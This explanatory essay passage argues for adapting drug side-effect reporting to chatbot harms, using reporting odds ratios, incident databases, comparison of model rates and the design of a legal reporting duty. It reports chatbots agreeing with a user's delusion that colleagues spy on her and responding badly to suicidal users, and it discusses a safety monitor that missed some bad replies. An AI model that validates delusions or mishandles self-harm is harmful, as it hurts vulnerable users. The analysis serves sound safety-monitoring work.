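Under a common rule, a ratio counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and the whole 95% interval lies above 1. Here the interval ran from 3.3 to 7.8. But the ratio doesn't mean that semaglutide makes panic attacks five times as likely, because the calculation doesn't include how many people took either drug.

Clinicians then have to read the reports behind the signal. They check whether the reaction is new, whether the reports are detailed enough to assess and whether the cases resemble one another (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). Sometimes a few cases are enough to start an investigation. Cave describes a small number of reports that patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, had developed calciphylaxis, a rare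 disease that causes wounds that don't heal. The regulator searched for more evidence, and the drug's product information now carries a warning.

Linking a drug to a common problem such as suicidal thoughts takes much more evidence, because many patients would have the problem anyway. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking semaglutide and related drugs. FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, then used insurance claims to compare self-harm among 2.2 million people starting either these drugs or another type of diabetes drug. It found no increased risk and asked manufacturers to remove a suicide warning from the weight-loss versions. The reports gave the FDA good reason to investigate, but it needed two and a half years and other kinds of data to reach an answer.

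Most signals of possible new drug reactions found in databases of side-effect reports get no follow-up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for later studies of 56 suspected reactions published from these databases and found none that confirmed any of them. A chatbot regulator that collected reports without a budget for follow-up would probably end up with a similar list of unresolved suspicions.

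### Under-reporting and publicity

Most side effects of drugs are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) compared the reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection with those in the official systems, and found that a median of 94% went unreported across 37 studies in 12 countries, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. The MHRA argues that under-reporting is less of a problem for serious reactions and does not stop it from spotting important new ones, according to Chemist+Druggist's *Why aren’t pharmacists reporting more adverse drug reactions?*. The reports may be enough to detect a reaction, but not to calculate how often it occurs. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die, as many as 96% of cases may go unreported.

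Publicity changes how many people report, which undermines the comparisons over time that stable under-reporting would allow. European regulators opened a safety review of semaglutide's drug class in July 2023. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 in 2023–2024. When Melamed and colleagues used only reports from before the review and adjusted for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug, the ratio fell from 5.1 to 1.4, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.8 that is compatible with no difference.

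Publicity may not explain every such signal. *Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* found that the signal for suicidal thoughts with the same class of drugs was larger among reports from health professionals alone. But news coverage may influence professionals' reports too. The FDA's trial data are stronger evidence than either set of reports.

Reports about chatbots would be at least as sensitive to news coverage, since James of the Human Line Project and the Danish patient both came forward after reading newspaper articles. Such publicity helps find cases, but it would also make monthly totals jump even when the chatbots had not changed.

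### How far the comparison with drugs holds

As with drugs, the worst suspected harms from chatbots are too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. Reports about chatbots could contain better evidence than reports about drugs, because a transcript records exactly what the chatbot said, and no equivalent record exists of what a drug did inside a patient.

A medicine keeps the same active ingredient from month to month, while a developer can change a chatbot overnight without telling anyone. Suppose a faulty update triples the rate of harmful replies and stays live for four days of a 91-day quarter. The quarterly rate would rise by only 9%, which a regulator could dismiss as noise. Separate rates for each version would show the threefold increase.

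Chatbots also have no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the patient's history, chooses the dose and may see the patient again, and the prescription leaves a record. The FDA could compare 2.2 million patients because insurers had records of their prescriptions. No insurer has a record of Ruth's chatbot use, and nobody was due to ask her how it was affecting her.

Two users of the same model can also receive opposite advice, depending on what they wrote and what is in the chatbot's memory. A report that someone used ChatGPT for six weeks therefore gives much less information about their exposure than a report that someone took 10 milligrams of a drug a day for six weeks. An investigator would need to know what the chatbot wrote.

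The usual statistics would also work badly. The reporting odds ratio compares one product with others in the same database. In a database of chatbots alone, a harm that they all caused equally would not stand out. In a database that also included drugs and devices, chatbots would stand out for psychiatric problems even if they were harmless, because few reports about them would describe physical problems such as rashes. Rates based on the number of users would be more informative, and developers have the records to calculate them.

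### Why 77 incidents are not worse than eight

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to study trends in AI harm while good data are lacking. An analyst starts with a four-part question: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The table shows the question from the paper's self-harm case study beside one that would cover Ruth's six weeks.

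| Part | What it specifies | Self-harm case study | Users like Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | US users' conversations with chatbots | Adults' conversations with one model version |
| Opportunity | What makes the harm possible | The user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user says that colleagues are spying on them |
| Risk event | What to count | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them | The chatbot agrees |
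| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year | A week |

"Are chatbots making people ill?" contains none of these parts, so two analysts could answer it with entirely different data and both be right.

For the case study, the researchers searched an AI incident monitor that is built from news articles and run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They found eight matching incidents for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the risks of chatbots, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Chance could easily explain the difference between such small numbers.

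The monitor overcounts incidents partly because it groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can be counted as a new incident. A single entry can also combine very different material. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response* covers a suicide, Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s and several articles about improvements to ChatGPT. According to the monitor's notes, some of those articles don't describe an incident.

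News coverage also focuses on lawsuits and dramatic deaths. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found that media reports of psychiatric harm concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Gradual harm, such as a woman in her fifties slowly ceasing to see her friends, is unlikely to make the news.

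In a second news-based collection, the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using software, they estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that total came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users and the other about harmful chatbot personas. A graph of the totals would show an apparent surge in harm that mainly reflected a company's press statement.

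The researchers therefore estimated harm and exposure separately for the United States, using the number of chatbot users and OpenAI's published figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

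On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew. In 59% of the model's simulations, use grew and harm per use fell. Harm per use rose in 10%, and in the remaining 32% the trends were too close to flat to classify.

The method is sound, but the data are much weaker than the table suggests. The researchers applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to both years and to every company's chatbot, so the threefold increase in exposure comes entirely from growth in users. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests rather than ordinary conversations, so 4 million is probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and conclude that measuring harms this private requires surveys and company data, because individual incident reports can't capture them.

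### Comparing two models

Company data would still be misleading if each company collected them differently. Suppose one developer confirms 40 serious events among users of model A, and another confirms 90 among users of model B over the same period. Model A was used for 200 million user-weeks and model B for 150 million, where a user-week is one person using the chatbot in one week.

rate for A = 40 ÷ 200 million = 0.2 per million user-weeks

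rate for B = 90 ÷ 150 million = 0.6 per million user-weeks

ratio = 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3

With so few events, some of the difference could be due to chance. The standard formula for a 95% interval gives:

3 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/90)) ≈ 2.1 to 4.4

Although the whole interval is well above 1, a regulator could be wrong to conclude that B is clearly more dangerous, because B's developer may search harder for events. If it finds half of all events while A's developer finds a quarter, the true numbers are 180 for B and 160 for A.

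true ratio = (180 ÷ 150 million) ÷ (160 ÷ 200 million) = 1.5

The apparent ratio was twice the true ratio because B's developer was better at finding events. If B's developer had found events four times as often as A's, the true ratio would be 0.75 and A would be the more dangerous model. The interval of 2.1 to 4.4 accounts only for chance, not for differences in how well the developers find events.

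Rates per user-week can mislead too. If B's users chat for three times as long as A's, the two models have the same apparent rate per hour. The hourly rate might be the fairer comparison, unless B is designed to keep people talking, in which case dividing by hours would hide some of the harm. Developers should therefore report both rates.

### What a useful duty would have to specify

Each way in which the comparison can fail points to something a law should settle in advance, and each remedy has a cost.

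| What the law should specify | What goes wrong without it | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of an event | A counts only deaths, while B also counts hospital admissions | Clinicians have to agree on criteria, and a count misses harms that nobody foresaw |
| Standard search effort | B looks harder and seems more dangerous | Companies that don't scan conversations have to start |
| Denominators | Ninety events could mean a high rate or a low one | Companies reveal how much people use their products |
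| Model versions | A faulty update disappears into an average | Companies have to log every change, and rates for little-used versions are unreliable |
| Independent recipient | Each company publishes the comparison that suits it | The public pays for staff and systems |
| Protection for reporters | Lawyers tell staff not to confirm events | Families may lose evidence |
| Audit | Nobody can tell a safe product from a careless search | Outsiders read some private conversations |

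Reportable harm is easiest to define for deaths and hardest for psychosis, which has no agreed criteria for identifying cases linked to chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to agree on some. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a much broader category of unintended negative outcomes, including emotional and relational ones, that occur around the time someone uses a chatbot. This category would suit a form for worried relatives, because they wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. It would be useless for comparing one chatbot with another, because it could include distress caused by a bad week at work.

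A regulator could standardise the search by giving every developer's classifier the same test conversations and publishing the share it detects. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tried something similar with an independent monitor and 100 conversations written by clinicians. The monitor flagged every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm. But it flagged only 74% of those in which the chatbot handled self-harm badly, and with so few examples the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 90%. A single detection rate for the whole system would have hidden that weakness. The monitor's eight categories also didn't include delusions, so it had no label for a chatbot that agrees with Ruth about her colleagues.

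The black triangle is a useful precedent for model versions. Developers could report weekly for the first few months after a major update and quarterly after that, which would concentrate reporting in the period when little is known about how the new version behaves.

An independent recipient would need a database, and clinicians and statisticians to read the reports. The FDA's seven old reporting databases cost about $37 million a year to run, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. They covered products from cosmetics to heart valves, so a database for chatbots alone should cost much less. But the staff would also need funding, and Loke's 56 unresolved signals suggest that possible harms go unresolved when nobody pays for people to review the reports.

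Companies and their staff both need protection when they report harms. A chatbot law could follow the FDA in not treating a report as an admission of fault, while still letting courts see the conversation itself so that families keep their best evidence. For staff, the law could copy the FDA's plan to accept whistleblowers' submissions through its new system.

Auditors could check a developer's count by having two clinicians read the same 2,000 flagged conversations. If each clinician spent ten minutes per conversation, the review would take about 670 hours in total, less than a quarter's work for two full-time clinicians. Missed cases are harder to find, since 2,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random might not contain any. Auditors could instead have simulated users talk to the chatbot without warning the developer, then check whether the developer's system flagged those conversations.

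### Why to start with aggregate reports

A duty to report every individual crisis would soon overwhelm its recipient. OpenAI's 2025 estimate of suicidal planning covered 1.2 million users a week. If the company reported just one in a thousand of them, it would file about 62,000 reports a year, slightly more than the Yellow Card scheme receives for all medicines and devices in Britain. In most of these reports, the company wouldn't know what later happened to the person.

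Totals are a much more efficient way to use the same information. Chance alone can shift a count of 40 events by about 30% in either direction, but a count of 150,000 flagged users by only about 0.5%. A regulator could therefore detect a small change between two versions of a chatbot, if the classifier stayed the same. Totals also don't identify anyone, and a developer can produce them from a sample.

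The most useful figure would be the share of risky conversations in which each version of a chatbot responds badly. California's yearly count of crisis referrals can't provide that. A quarterly report could give the share for a few well-defined situations, such as when a user describes a plan to die or believes that people are spying on them. These figures would measure in real use what Mengesha and colleagues had to infer from test scores.

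But a total includes only the harms that someone has already decided to count. Nobody was counting calciphylaxis among warfarin patients before the first reports arrived. Doctors and relatives therefore need somewhere to report unexpected harms, and the Yellow Card scheme could be adapted for this, since it already covers medical devices that use AI. Deaths also need individual, confidential reports from the beginning, because each one may reveal a fault that a developer can fix.

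Reports on other individual cases could wait until a year or two of totals had shown which situations went wrong most often. The regulator could then ask for a few hundred full case reports on those situations, with names removed. If chatbots were still agreeing with people like Ruth in the sixth week of a delusion, clinicians could read those conversations to find where a different reply might have helped.
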